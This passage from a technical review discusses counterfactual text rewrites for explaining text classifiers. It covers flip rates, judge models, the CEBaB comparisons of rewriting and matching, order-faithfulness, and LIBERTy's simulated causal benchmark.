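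Even so, the best sexism classifier was trained on the mixture, in which roughly two fifths of the edits were still sexist if the measured failure rates hold for the whole set. Human edits don't always improve training either. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) compared human-edited inference problems, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, with a similar amount of unedited data. The edits didn't improve results on new kinds of data and sometimes made the models less robust. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (2022) found that models trained on edited data more often flagged harmless texts that mention identity groups. How well a set of edits trains a classifier is therefore weak evidence about whether each edit isolates one property.

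### Filtered rewrites of inference problems

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) reported in *DISCO*, a year before Sen and colleagues' study, that rewrites could flip labels slightly more often than human edits. They worked on inference problems, each made up of a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the premise rules it out, and "neutral" otherwise. For example, "A woman is cutting something with scissors" entails "A woman uses a tool".

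DISCO first splits the premise into phrases and blanks out one of them. GPT-3 then fills the blank so that a chosen new label should apply. Nobody knows in advance which phrase matters, so the process repeats for every phrase and produces far more rewrites than it needs. Simple rules discard those that copy the instructions or rely on easy tricks such as negation words. Finally, a second model trained on inference problems computes how far the edit raised the probability of the new label:

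> Δ = p(new label | edited premise, hypothesis) − p(new label | original premise, hypothesis)

DISCO keeps the rewrites with a large rise. Chen and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 510 randomly sampled problems, and compared the results with the inference edits that Kaushik and colleagues had collected from people. The average flip rate was 83.14% for DISCO and 82.55% for the human edits.

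It is fairest to call GPT-3 and people tied. Chen and colleagues conclude that their data exceeds human performance, but the difference is three problems in 510, and it reverses if all six possible label changes count equally, with people ahead by 82.5% to 81.9%. GPT-3 was better at turning contradictions into entailments (92% against 82%), and people were better at producing contradictions (86% against 76% to 79%).

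The large gap between this result and the failures that Sen and colleagues found is partly due to the filter, since DISCO's flip rate covers only the rewrites that passed it, while Sen and colleagues counted nearly everything their models returned. The task also matters, because changing one fact in a premise can be enough to alter what follows from it, whereas a prejudice may run through a whole sentence.

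Inference labels are less clear-cut than opinions of a restaurant's food, which may explain why human edits reached only 83% here, even though Kaushik and colleagues had asked three other workers to verify each problem and discarded about 9% of the data. One worker changed the scissors premise to "A woman is reading something about scissors", and the dataset labels the result a contradiction of "A woman uses a tool", though a reader could just as well call it neutral. When Chen and colleagues required only that the new label differ from the old one, the flip rates rose to 93% for DISCO and 88% for people.

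GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are now several generations old, so these failure rates can't be assumed to hold for current models. The effect of filtering is a more lasting concern. A filter like DISCO's is useful for training data but risky for measuring effects, because it favours edits that a model responds to strongly. If the classifier under study responds to the same wording as the filter model, the edits that pass the filter will exaggerate the concept's effect on the classifier.

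### Who decides whether the label flipped

Human annotation costs money, so researchers often use another model to judge whether an edit worked. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 judge models with 90 human participants. Five open language models generated the rewrites, using two prompting methods. The datasets covered news topics, the sentiment of film reviews and inference problems. The participants labelled 45 rewrites for each combination of model, method and dataset.

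The table gives the flip rates for one of the five, Qwen2.5-7B, with one prompting method. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues report the judges' results as differences from the human figures. The rates below are calculated by taking each difference as the human figure minus the judge's, because the reverse would put some rates above 100%.

| Judge | News topic | Film sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
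| People | 80% | 62% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B itself | 60% | 86% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61% | 85% | 65% |
| Phi4-14B | 61% | 86% | 65% |
| Mistral-Large | 31% | 84% | 62% |
| BERT, fine-tuned on the dataset | 35% | 85% | 66% |

For news topics, the measured flip rate ranges from 31% to 61% depending on the judge, while people put it at 80%. Compared with people, all the judges count too few flips on news and inference and too many on sentiment, so no single correction would make their rates match the human ones.

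Across all the experiments, the judges closest to people were general-purpose models from a different family than the model that wrote the rewrites. The fine-tuned classifiers were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts from the three datasets, but they matched the human flip rates poorly. Even the best judge differed from people by 22.78 percentage points on average.

The human figures also have weaknesses. With 45 rewrites per sample, chance could easily move a rate by ten points, and agreement between the annotators was only moderate. On inference problems, people put the flip rate at exactly 100% for all five models and both prompting methods, which looks suspiciously perfect. Annotators for *DISCO* found 88% to 93% under the same definition of a flip. The true gap between judges and people on inference problems may therefore be smaller than it appears.

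Some studies instead use "label flip" to mean a change in the classifier's prediction. In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) found that edits by language models read naturally but often left a BERT classifier's prediction unchanged. That is a failure if the goal is to find the smallest change that reverses a decision, but an unchanged prediction may be the correct result for someone measuring a concept's effect.

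iFlip, a method from Wang, Wang and Feldhus (2026), in *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement*, pursues flips of this second kind by repeated correction. A language model edits the text, and the classifier under study labels the result. If the prediction isn't the desired one, the language model receives feedback and tries again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that influenced it most, or the language model's own written critique. The loop ends at the first success or after a fixed number of rounds.

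Repeated correction can make edits more likely to change a classifier's prediction. When Qwen3-32B edited film reviews with a single plain prompt, 68% of the rewrites changed BERT's prediction. With iFlip and written critiques, 98% did, and the rewrites stayed almost as similar to the originals. For news articles, the rate rose from 16% to 73%, but similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.54 because the edits were much heavier.

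Measuring a concept's effect with a loop that rewrites a review until the classifier's output changes would be circular. Even a classifier that ignored restaurant noise would seem to respond to it once the rewrites had altered enough other things. It would be safer to repeat the edit until a person or an independent judge agreed that the review now complains about noise, and to accept the edit before anyone looks at the classifier's output.

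### How failed edits shrink an effect

In CEBaB, changing the food from bad to good raised people's ratings by 1.84 stars on average. Suppose that this is the true effect, and that a language model repeats the edits but fails 30% of the time, leaving the rating of those reviews unchanged. The estimate would be

> 0.70 × 1.84 + 0.30 × 0 ≈ 1.29 stars

More generally, if *q* is the share of failed edits,

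> estimated effect = (1 − q) × true effect + q × average effect of the failed edits

If the failed edits have no effect, ChatGPT's failure rates of 14% and 42% would reduce an estimate of 1.84 stars to 1.58 and 1.07. CEBaB's failure rate of 1% would reduce it to 1.82.

Shrinkage can also change which concept appears to matter most. Better service raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars. If half the food edits failed and all the service edits succeeded, the estimate for food would fall to 0.92, and service would wrongly appear to matter more than food.

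Dividing 1.29 by 0.70 recovers the true effect only if the failed edits do nothing and are equally common among reviews with large and small effects. Either assumption could be wrong. A rewrite can leave the label unchanged and still shift a classifier's score, and a long review that praises the food five times is harder to edit than a short one. The correction also needs an accurate failure rate. If a lenient judge reported that only 10% of the edits had failed, the corrected estimate would be 1.43 stars.

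An edit can reach its goal and also make off-target changes, so even a perfect flip rate would not show that the edits changed only what they were meant to change. Reber and colleagues address this problem in their audits of reward models. Failed edits and off-target changes can also cancel out in the average. Suppose the true effect is 1.84 stars for every review, 30% of the edits do nothing, and the rest also make the whole review warmer, which adds 0.79 stars. The average estimate is then 0.70 × (1.84 + 0.79) = 1.84 stars, which is correct, but the estimate for each review is wrong by at least 0.79 stars.

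## Language-model rewrites scored against human edits

For explaining a classifier, how far failed rewrites shift the estimated effect matters more than how often rewrites fail. CEBaB lets researchers measure this shift relative to human edits. For a given review and edit goal, a researcher runs the classifier on a crowdworker's edit and on a language model's rewrite, then compares the two estimated effects.

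In 2022, Wu and colleagues compared GPT-3 rewrites with their Causal Proxy Models. GPT-3 came only slightly behind their best model when human edits were available, but did much worse with sampled reviews. A year later, Gat and colleagues focused on rewrites and compared them with several kinds of matching.

Neither rewriting nor matching depends on the classifier, so researchers can run several classifiers on the same set of counterfactual texts, whereas a Causal Proxy Model explains only the classifier it imitates.

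### What the prompt holds fixed

A researcher needs a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what, before telling a language model what to keep unchanged. For CEBaB, Gat and colleagues assume that an unobserved state of the world influences all four concepts, and that these concepts influence both the review and its star rating. In their graph, a separate background factor, which includes things like style and length, influences only the review.

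They choose what to hold fixed with the back-door criterion, a rule from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. The fixed variables must block every path between the concept and the output that starts with an arrow pointing into the concept, and none of them may be a consequence of the concept. When the concept is service, one such path runs from service back to the state of the world, then through food and the text to the classifier's output. Holding food fixed blocks this path, and ambiance and noise must be held fixed for the same reason. The star rating must be free to change because service affects it.

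The prompt then states the change and lists the confounders to preserve. For the lobster review, this means asking for good service while keeping the food, ambiance and noise as they are. If the graph contains mediators, the prompt can add that the change might affect them.

None of CEBaB's concepts causes another, so Gat and colleagues illustrate mediators with a message from a patient who has a severe cough, a sore throat and a dulled sense of taste. In their graph, one disease causes both the cough and the dulled taste, so taste is a confounder. The sore throat is a mediator because a severe cough can cause it.

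To estimate the direct effect of the cough, they told GPT-4 to weaken it and keep the other two symptoms fixed. Both rewrites they print change only the description of the cough. To estimate the total effect, they kept only the taste fixed and added to the prompt, "Notice that a cough could impact the sore throat." One rewrite then reduced the sore throat to "a slight soreness", and the other barely changed it.

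GPT-4 has to guess how often, among real patients, a milder cough would come with a milder sore throat. Gat and colleagues acknowledge that language models may guess wrong. They suggest reweighting the rewrites by the correct probabilities, but this requires knowing those probabilities. Their main results can't show how serious the problem is, because the CEBaB graph has no mediators between concepts.

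Gat and colleagues generated rewrites for CEBaB in three ways. Two used ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), with either a zero-shot prompt, which contains only the instruction, or a few-shot prompt, which adds three human edits as examples. The few-shot prompts for all four concepts need only 12 human edits. For the third, they fine-tuned T5, a much smaller model from Google, on reviews paired with human edits from CEBaB's inclusive training set.

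### Matching with a learned embedding

In timing tests by Gat and colleagues, rewriting was much slower than matching. ChatGPT took about 245 seconds to produce one rewrite for each of 100 reviews, while their matching method found matches for all 100 in 0.27 seconds.

The matching methods search half of CEBaB's exclusive training set, a little over 700 reviews, and consider only those that already have the desired value of the concept, such as good service. Most of the methods then pick the review with the most similar embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. Two texts count as similar if their lists point in nearly the same direction.

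A general-purpose embedding might prefer another review about lobster to one that agrees on the ambiance. Gat and colleagues therefore trained their own. For each training review and change, they collected four groups of texts, which the embedding should rank in this order of similarity to the original:

1. ChatGPT rewrites that make the intended change.
2. Real reviews with the desired value of the concept and the same values of the confounders.
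3. ChatGPT rewrites that change the wrong concept.
4. Real reviews whose confounders have different values.

Suppose the goal is to edit the lobster review so that it describes good service. "Excellent lobster and rude waiter" belongs to group 3, because it omits the decor and still describes the waiter as rude. "Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food" belongs to group 4.

Training minimizes a contrastive loss for each of the six pairings of groups:

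> loss = −log [ P / (P + N) ]

Here *P* is the sum of the scores for the texts in the group that should rank higher, and *N* is the same sum for the other group. Each text's score grows exponentially with its similarity to the original. The loss is close to zero when the first group is much more similar to the original than the second, so training pulls the first group closer and pushes the second away. After training, the search no longer needs a language model.

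The ChatGPT rewrites made little difference. An embedding trained without them had an average L2 distance of 0.66 on the ordinary pool of reviews, compared with 0.65 for the full version. The method also didn't need human concept labels, because labels predicted by ChatGPT worked just as well.

The pool seems to be the main limit on the method's accuracy. When Gat and colleagues added the reference human edits to the pool, the method's average error fell from 0.52 to 0.09, which means that the search usually found the right text if it was there. In practice the right text is never there, because a pool that already contained the counterfactual would make the method unnecessary.

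### Results for five classifiers

For each test case, Gat and colleagues estimate the effect by replacing the human edit with the rewrite or match. They measure how far this estimate is from the reference effect with CEBaB's L2 distance, cosine distance and norm difference, and average the results over all 24 possible changes.

The explanations covered five classifiers. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, were fine-tuned on original reviews only. The other two, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2, were prompted for a star rating without any training on the task.

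The first three columns below are averages over the five classifiers, with each estimate using one counterfactual. The fourth column averages those three measures, and the last gives the same average with ten counterfactuals.

| Source of the counterfactual | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Average, one | Average, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned on human edits | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
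| ChatGPT, few-shot | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching, learned embedding | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Approx | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Random match | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewrites clearly beat matching here. Even the zero-shot prompt, which uses no human edits, has an average error about 40% lower than the best practical matching method. Approx, the sampling baseline that performed best in the original CEBaB comparison, does only slightly better than a random match. The random match is also drawn from reviews with the desired concept value, though, which makes it a stronger baseline than its name suggests.

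The differences among the three kinds of rewrite are much smaller but consistent. For every classifier, T5 has the lowest L2 distance of the three and zero-shot ChatGPT the highest. Gat and colleagues conclude that anyone who already has pairs of reviews and human edits should fine-tune a small model. But some of T5's advantage, like that of the Causal Proxy Models, may come from having learned the workers' shared habits.

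With only twelve human edits, few-shot ChatGPT also seems to do about as well as the Causal Proxy Model, a custom explainer that Wu and colleagues trained on thousands of human edits. For BERT, ChatGPT has an L2 distance of 0.45, a cosine distance of 0.29 and a norm difference of 0.23, compared with 0.45, 0.35 and 0.24 for the proxy model. The comparison is rough because the two teams trained their own copies of BERT and averaged differently, but the scales must be similar because Approx has an L2 distance of 0.81 in both studies.

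### How large an error of 0.30 is

The overall average mixes three measures and has no natural unit. The L2 distance is easier to interpret, because the reference effect and the estimate both subtract the classifier's output on the same original review. That output cancels:

> r − e = [ f(human edit) − f(x) ] − [ f(rewrite) − f(x) ] = f(human edit) − f(rewrite)

So the L2 distance just measures how differently the classifier scores the person's text and the language model's text.

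For few-shot ChatGPT, this distance is 0.40 on average, about half that of a random match. The distance would be about 0.40 if, for example, the classifier gave two stars a probability 28 percentage points higher for the rewrite than for the human edit, and three stars a probability 28 points lower. An error of this size is not small. In the invented lobster example, it would be two thirds of the whole effect of changing the food, which had a length of 0.60.

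The average would also be 0.40 if the classifier gave identical outputs for 72% of the pairs and, for the other 28%, assigned all its probability to one rating for the human edit and to a different rating for the rewrite. Most individual explanations would then be perfect and the rest useless. The published averages don't show which pattern occurred, which limits their use for explaining a single decision.

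Some of the error also comes from arbitrary choices in the single human edit. A second worker's edit would have some error too. ChatGPT may be close to human performance, but we can't tell without knowing how large that error would be.

### Averaging over several counterfactuals

A simple way to reduce the error is to produce several counterfactuals and average the classifier's outputs:

> estimate = [ f(x̃₁) + f(x̃₂) + … + f(x̃_K) ] / K − f(x)

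Gat and colleagues generated multiple rewrites by repeatedly sampling from the language model, and found multiple matches by taking the *K* most similar reviews. Using ten counterfactuals instead of one improved every method's overall average.

The gain is smaller for zero-shot ChatGPT, which improves from 0.32 to 0.29, than for the random match, which improves from 0.66 to 0.54. Averaging ten random reviews with the right concept value works nearly as well as using the single best match from the learned embedding (0.52).

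The reason is easiest to see by extending the breakdown of the reference effect used for CEBaB, r = τ + b + ε, where τ is the true effect, *b* the editors' systematic bias and ε the accident of one particular edit. Let *b′* be the systematic bias of the rewrites and ε′ the accident of one rewrite. If the accidents are independent, the expected squared L2 distance is

> E‖r − e‖² = ‖b − b′‖² + E‖ε‖² + E‖ε′‖² / K

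Averaging shrinks only the last term. That term is large for random matches, which differ greatly from one another, so averaging helps them a lot. Repeated rewrites of one review by the same model tend to be similar, so most of their error remains after averaging. With the zero-shot prompt, their L2 distance falls only from 0.42 to 0.37. The remaining error must come mainly from the single human edit or from systematic differences between how people and ChatGPT edit.

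The formula also contains *b − b′* rather than *b′* alone, so any bias that people and language models share cancels out, and the rewrites look better than they are. Toker and colleagues later argued that this imitation of human bias explains much of the rewrites' success on CEBaB.

For matching, increasing *K* eventually raises the error, because each additional match is less similar to the original. In tests on DistilBERT, the learned embedding did best with about 20 matches, and with 100 its error was as high as with one. Gat and colleagues used ten throughout without tuning the number.

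Averaging also takes little extra time. It adds no measurable time to matching, and getting ten ChatGPT rewrites of a review took 2.95 seconds, compared with 2.45 seconds for one.

### Order-faithfulness

Often the exact size of an effect is less important than the ranking. Someone auditing a hiring model may mainly want to know whether gender affects its output more than experience does. Gat and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for this, which they call order-faithfulness. An explanation method is order-faithful if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the true effect of that change is larger:

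> E[S(C₁)] > E[S(C₂)] if and only if effect(C₁) > effect(C₂)

*S* is the score the method gives to a change, and *E* is the average over the datasets that the data-generating process could produce. The effects are average concept effects, so the requirement does not cover individual texts.

In CEBaB, changing the food from bad to good raises BERT's rating by 1.90 stars, and doing the same for service raises it by 1.42. An explanation that reports 0.9 and 0.7 badly underestimates both effects but ranks them correctly. Reporting 1.45 and 1.50 would be much closer on both but would reverse their order. Requiring only the correct order therefore suits methods whose scores are on an arbitrary scale.

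Gat and colleagues then prove that an explanation based on approximate counterfactuals is order-faithful for every data-generating process and every pair of concept changes. They also prove that there is no such guarantee for non-causal methods, meaning those that use only the texts, the classifier's outputs and the values of the concept in question.

The first part sounds like a strong reason to trust rewrites, but it depends heavily on the definition of an approximate counterfactual. In the main text, Gat and colleagues use the term for any rewrite or match. The definition in the appendix is much narrower. Writing *x̃* for the approximate counterfactual and *x\** for the true one, it requires that

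> f(x̃) = f(x*) + ε, with E[ε] = 0

The classifier's expected output on the approximate counterfactual must equal its expected output on the true counterfactual. The outputs for any single rewrite can differ by any amount, as long as the differences average to zero.

The method averages f(x̃′) − f(x̃) over the dataset, where *x̃′* has the new concept value and *x̃* the old one. Since the errors average to zero, the expected result equals the true average effect, so the estimates are in the right order in expectation.

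The theorem thus assumes that rewrites have no systematic bias, which is the main doubt about them. Rewrites that often fail to make the intended change violate this assumption because their errors all push the measured effect towards zero. Rewrites also violate it if they make unintended changes that affect the classifier's output. For example, if rewrites meant to improve the ambiance also made the whole review warmer, and this added 0.2 stars to BERT's prediction, the measured effect of ambiance would rise from 1.27 to 1.47 stars, above the 1.42 for service.

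Having no bias is more than the ranking strictly needs. If the true effects are A₁ and A₂, with A₁ the larger, and the estimates have biases b₁ and b₂, the order survives whenever

> b₂ − b₁ < A₁ − A₂

A ranking from rewrites is more believable where the gaps are wide. Food and noise are 1.15 stars apart for BERT, so even crude rewrites should rank them correctly. Service and ambiance are only 0.15 apart, so a modest bias on one of them is enough to reverse the order.

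An off-target change matters only if it affects the classifier's output, so the same rewrites could give a correct ranking for one classifier and a wrong one for another.

### Why non-causal methods have no guarantee

The proof of the second part adds a hidden confounder. Suppose that food has a true effect of 1.5 stars on a classifier's output and service has a true effect of 1.0, and that a non-causal method ranks them correctly. Suppose also that every restaurant with bad food in the data belongs to one chain, which has no restaurants with good food.

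A second classifier could work like the first but add one star if the food is bad and subtract one if the restaurant belongs to the chain. In the data, these adjustments always occur together and cancel, so both classifiers give every review the same rating. A non-causal method must therefore give them the same explanation.

But the two respond differently to an edit. If someone makes the food good and leaves the restaurant in the chain, the second classifier takes away the extra star and keeps the penalty. Its true effect of food is only 0.5 stars, which is less than the effect of service, and the non-causal ranking is now wrong. (The formula printed in the paper has the plus and minus signs the other way round. That would raise the effect of food to 2.5 stars and leave the order unchanged, but swapping the signs repairs the proof.)

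This shows that a non-causal method can fail, but not how often. The construction needs a hidden factor that coincides perfectly with bad food, and real confounders are rarely so extreme. A language model's rewrite can fail here too. If it changed the food from bad to good and also removed the chain's name, it would change both adjustments at once and would not reveal the difference between the classifiers.

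### A second benchmark written by GPT-4

CEBaB covers only restaurant reviews, so Gat and colleagues wanted to repeat the comparison on another kind of text. Because human edits are expensive to collect, they had GPT-4 write the references, reasoning that language models had produced counterfactuals similar to human ones on CEBaB.

The new task is stance detection, deciding whether a tweet supports, opposes or is neutral about its subject. The tweets come from a 2016 research competition and cover abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. The concepts to explain are the writer's age (teenage or elderly), gender (female or male) and job (farmer or professor), each of which can also be unknown.

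Gat and colleagues built the benchmark in three steps:

1. They divided 4,000 tweets into training, matching, development and test sets, with the five subjects equally represented in each. They left 30% of the tweets as they were, with an unknown writer. For the other 70% they randomly chose two of the three writer concepts and assigned new values.
2. GPT-4 edited those 70% to sound as if the assigned person had written them, and judged the stance of the result.
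3. For each of the 500 test tweets, GPT-4 wrote six references, one for each of the two other values of age, gender and job.

In one example, step 2 rewrites a tweet about feminism in the voice of a teenage girl, so that it begins "OMG, like, I totally need feminism". Step 3 changes the speaker from a teenage girl to a farmer. "OMG" becomes "Gosh", and the man who shouted at her now does so while she is out in the fields.

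The assignment in step 1 was deliberately uneven so that the writer's profile would correlate with the stance. About 66% of the tweets assigned to farmers originally opposed their subject, compared with 25% of those assigned to professors. A classifier trained on this data can learn to treat rural vocabulary as a sign of opposition, and a good explanation should reveal this.

The two classifiers to be explained were DistilBERT, trained on the original stance labels, and RoBERTa, trained on GPT-4's labels. DistilBERT picked up the built-in correlations. Those correlations were weaker in GPT-4's labels because GPT-4 labeled 65% of the tweets neutral, compared with only 26% for the original annotators.

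ChatGPT generated the tested rewrites from zero-shot prompts only. Their average error was 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the learned embedding and 0.66 for a random match. These figures are averages over both classifiers, all three distance measures, and estimates from one and from ten counterfactuals. Gat and colleagues interpret the result as confirming their findings on CEBaB, but caution that the references are also model-generated.

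That caution deserves more weight than they give it. The prompts for the references and the rewrites are almost identical. Both give the subject and the writer's current profile, then ask the model to edit the tweet "to make it sound as if" someone else wrote it. The main difference is that GPT-4 also had to report the stance. So the 0.39 measures how closely two OpenAI models agree when they follow almost the same instruction. If both exaggerate the farmer's dialect in the same way, the error stays low, and there is no human edit to reveal the exaggeration.

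Matching was also at a disadvantage that it didn't have on CEBaB. To test how well the methods work on unfamiliar material, Gat and colleagues allowed only matches on a different subject, so a tweet about abortion might be matched with one about climate change, whereas a rewrite keeps the original subject. This rule accounts for part of the gap between 0.39 and 0.59.

The separate distance measures are less flattering to ChatGPT than the average:

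| Single counterfactual | L2: GPT-4 labels | Original labels | Cosine: GPT-4 labels | Original labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, zero-shot | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Matching, learned embedding | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Random match | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

ChatGPT's L2 error is less than half that of a random match. Its cosine distance, which measures whether the right stances gain and lose probability, is only modestly better than a random match's and far worse than the 0.31 it achieved on CEBaB.

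One possible reason is that many of the true effects here are tiny. If the writer's age barely changes a classifier's output, the reference effect is close to zero and its direction is mostly noise. The L2 distance will then be small for any method that leaves most of the tweet unchanged. Even a method that always reported no effect would have an L2 distance equal to the average length of the reference effects, which Gat and colleagues don't give. Small effects can't fully explain the results, though, because the cosine distance is still 0.65 for the classifier trained on the original labels, where the correlations were strong by design.

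Gat and colleagues call for harder benchmarks to show where rewrites fail. Toker and colleagues built one with references from a simulated process, and matching performed better than rewrites on it.

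## LIBERTy: counterfactuals from a simulated process

Crowdworkers and language models both start from a finished text and guess how it would have differed. For LIBERTy (LLM-based Interventional Benchmark for Explainability with Reference Targets), Toker and colleagues wrote the process that generates the texts, so they could run it again with one cause changed instead of guessing. The benchmark tests the rewriting method that two of its four authors, Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart, had recommended in the 2023 study.

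### Exact counterfactuals from templates

The simplest way to produce exact counterfactuals is to fill in the blanks in a template sentence. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, used such templates to build EEEC+, which extends an older dataset called EEEC. Each text describes a person in one of five moods, such as joy or fear, and a classifier has to name the mood. One text begins "Heidi found her in an amazing situation". To change the gender, a program replaces "Heidi" with "Hugh" and "her" with "him" and leaves every other word unchanged.

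The adjective alone determines the mood, so a sound classifier should ignore the gender. Lemberger and Saillenfest also made a version in which 80% of the joyful texts but only 20% of the others are about women. A classifier trained on this version can learn to associate women with joy, and swapping the names then measures how strongly. Each version has 40,000 texts, built from 242 sentences about a person and 102 neutral sentences added for variety.

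These counterfactuals are exact because the blanks hold everything that gender can affect. The choice of name is still slightly arbitrary, since the program has ten names for each group and could just as well have changed Heidi to Gavin. The bigger drawback is that gender changes a name and a pronoun but never a person's job or education, so EEEC+ can't be used to test how an explanation method handles mediators.

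### Structural causal models

A structural causal model can represent mediators because it uses equations instead of blanks. *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) defines such a model as a set of background variables that it doesn't explain, a set of variables that it does explain, and a function for each explained variable that computes its value from the other variables. The values of the background variables determine the values of all the explained ones.

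This gives counterfactuals a precise meaning. Let *M* be the model, *u* the background values, *X* the cause and *Y* the outcome. The value that *Y* would have had if *X* had been *x* is

> Yₓ(u) = the value of Y in Mₓ, given u

Here *Mₓ* is the original model with the equation for *X* replaced by the constant *x*. Only *X* and the variables that depend on it can change. When *Y* is a text, the result is a structural counterfactual.

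In LIBERTy's CV dataset, the model begins by drawing an applicant's gender, race and age group at random. It then computes six more concepts:

> education = 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise
>
> socioeconomic status = 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + noise
>
> work experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise
>
> volunteering = 0.2 × education + 0.3 × socioeconomic status + noise
>
> certificates = 0.15 × (education + work experience) + noise
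>
> quality = 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + work experience) + noise

All the concepts are coded as whole numbers. Education, for example, runs from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate, and gender is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. The model rounds each sum to the nearest allowed level. The noise terms are separate random draws that stand for everything else that affects an applicant.

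The last function in the model is GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. It receives the concept values and writes a personal statement for a job application. The classifiers that LIBERTy explains then predict the applicant's quality from this statement.

### One applicant in three steps

Toker and colleagues present a statement by a 41-year-old Black woman who works in digital marketing. She has a high-school education, nine years of experience and a low socioeconomic status. They ask what she would have written if her socioeconomic status had been medium, and answer using a procedure from Pearl.

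1. Abduction fixes the background inputs. Normally an analyst has to infer these from what is visible, but Toker and colleagues simply recorded them when they generated the original.
2. Action sets the socioeconomic status to medium, whatever its equation says.
3. Prediction recomputes everything that depends on the status, here volunteering and quality. GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the updated values.

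The sum for volunteering rises by 0.3, too little to make this applicant a volunteer, so her other listed concepts stay the same. In the original statement she has thrived "despite coming from a low socioeconomic background", while in the new one her medium background has given her "a strong work ethic and a drive to excel". Both statements mention the time she interrupted a family dinner to explain a testing strategy.

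The new statement also credits her with leading teams, which the original doesn't mention. This would count as an off-target change if a crowdworker had added it, but in LIBERTy it counts as part of the effect of socioeconomic status, because GPT-4o is part of the simulated process and writes this when the status is medium.

Changing the same applicant's gender has wider consequences. The table gives invented values for her noise terms that fit her published profile, and compares her with her male counterfactual.

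| | Noise | Woman: sum | Level | Man: sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.0 | 0.40 | High school | 0.80 | Bachelor's |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.1 | 0.35 | Low | 0.80 | Medium |
| Work experience | 0.2 | 0.70 | 6–10 years | 1.00 | 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | −0.3 | −0.30 | No | 0.20 | No |
| Certificates | 0.1 | 0.25 | No | 0.40 | No |
| Quality | 0.0 | 0.30 | Not recommended | 0.60 | Potential hire |

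The man has a degree and a higher status, so GPT-4o would have to mention both in his statement. If the noise for education had been −0.4, the man would have stopped at high school too, although the woman's profile would be the same.

In a published example from the workplace-violence dataset, changing a psychiatric nurse from male to female also moves the nurse to intensive care, because gender contributes 0.5 to the sum that determines the department.

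### Removing chance from the writing

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a raw score *y* for every possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities:

> p(token i) = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ / T)

*T* is the temperature. The program then normally draws a token at random according to these probabilities. As *T* approaches zero, the probability of the highest-scoring token approaches one, and the choice is no longer random.

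Toker and colleagues set the temperature to zero because each random draw would be another background input that they could neither record nor repeat. Otherwise, the original and the counterfactual would differ in more than the changed concept and its consequences. They report that random sampling often produced an entirely new story even when the instructions differed in only one concept value.

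Without randomness, however, GPT-4o writes only one text for each combination of concept values, and Toker and colleagues found these texts generic and repetitive. They restored variety by adding two more background inputs, which they could record.

A persona supplies personal details, which for the CV data are the applicant's reason for choosing the career, a professional skill and a family anecdote, such as the interrupted dinner. A template is an outline taken from a real document. Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro wrote 990 personas for the CV data and derived 1,235 templates from 342 real personal statements, so each combination of concept values can lead to about 1.2 million different texts. The original and its counterfactual share a persona and a template, which keeps the story similar.

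Setting the temperature to zero should make GPT-4o's output repeatable, but it doesn't always. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4o ten times at temperature zero on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, with worked examples in the prompt. All ten answers were word-for-word identical for between 0% and 46% of the questions, depending on the set. Longer outputs were less stable. A smaller model gave repeatable results when they ran it on their own machines without the usual techniques for speeding up computation, so the variation probably comes from how companies run the models.

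LIBERTy's texts have more than 300 words, and GPT-4o runs on servers that the researchers don't control. Their claim that the reference effects are exact therefore holds for the process as they define it, but only approximately for the texts they collected. The shared persona and template should limit the noise in generation. Generating a sample of the texts twice and comparing a classifier's outputs would show how much noise remains, but Toker and colleagues don't report such a test.

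### Three datasets

| | Text | Label to predict | Test texts | Pairs | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interview with a nurse | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,756 | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | Post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 1,243 | 932 | 311 |
| CV screening | Personal statement | Quality of the applicant | 1,332 | 998 | 313 |

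Each pair consists of an original and one counterfactual. Toker and colleagues chose three concept changes at random for each original, so the violence data contain 439 originals and 1,317 counterfactuals. Each dataset also has 2,000 texts without counterfactuals, of which 1,500 are for training and testing the classifiers and 500 are for training the explanation methods.

The workplace-violence data consist of simulated interviews between nurses and a human-resources department. The causal graph is a simplified version of one from the Minnesota Nurses' Study, a survey of violence against nurses. Gender, age and race influence a nurse's licence, department, seniority and length of service, and all seven concepts influence the risk of violence. The templates combine, in random order, questions from a bank of ten for each concept.

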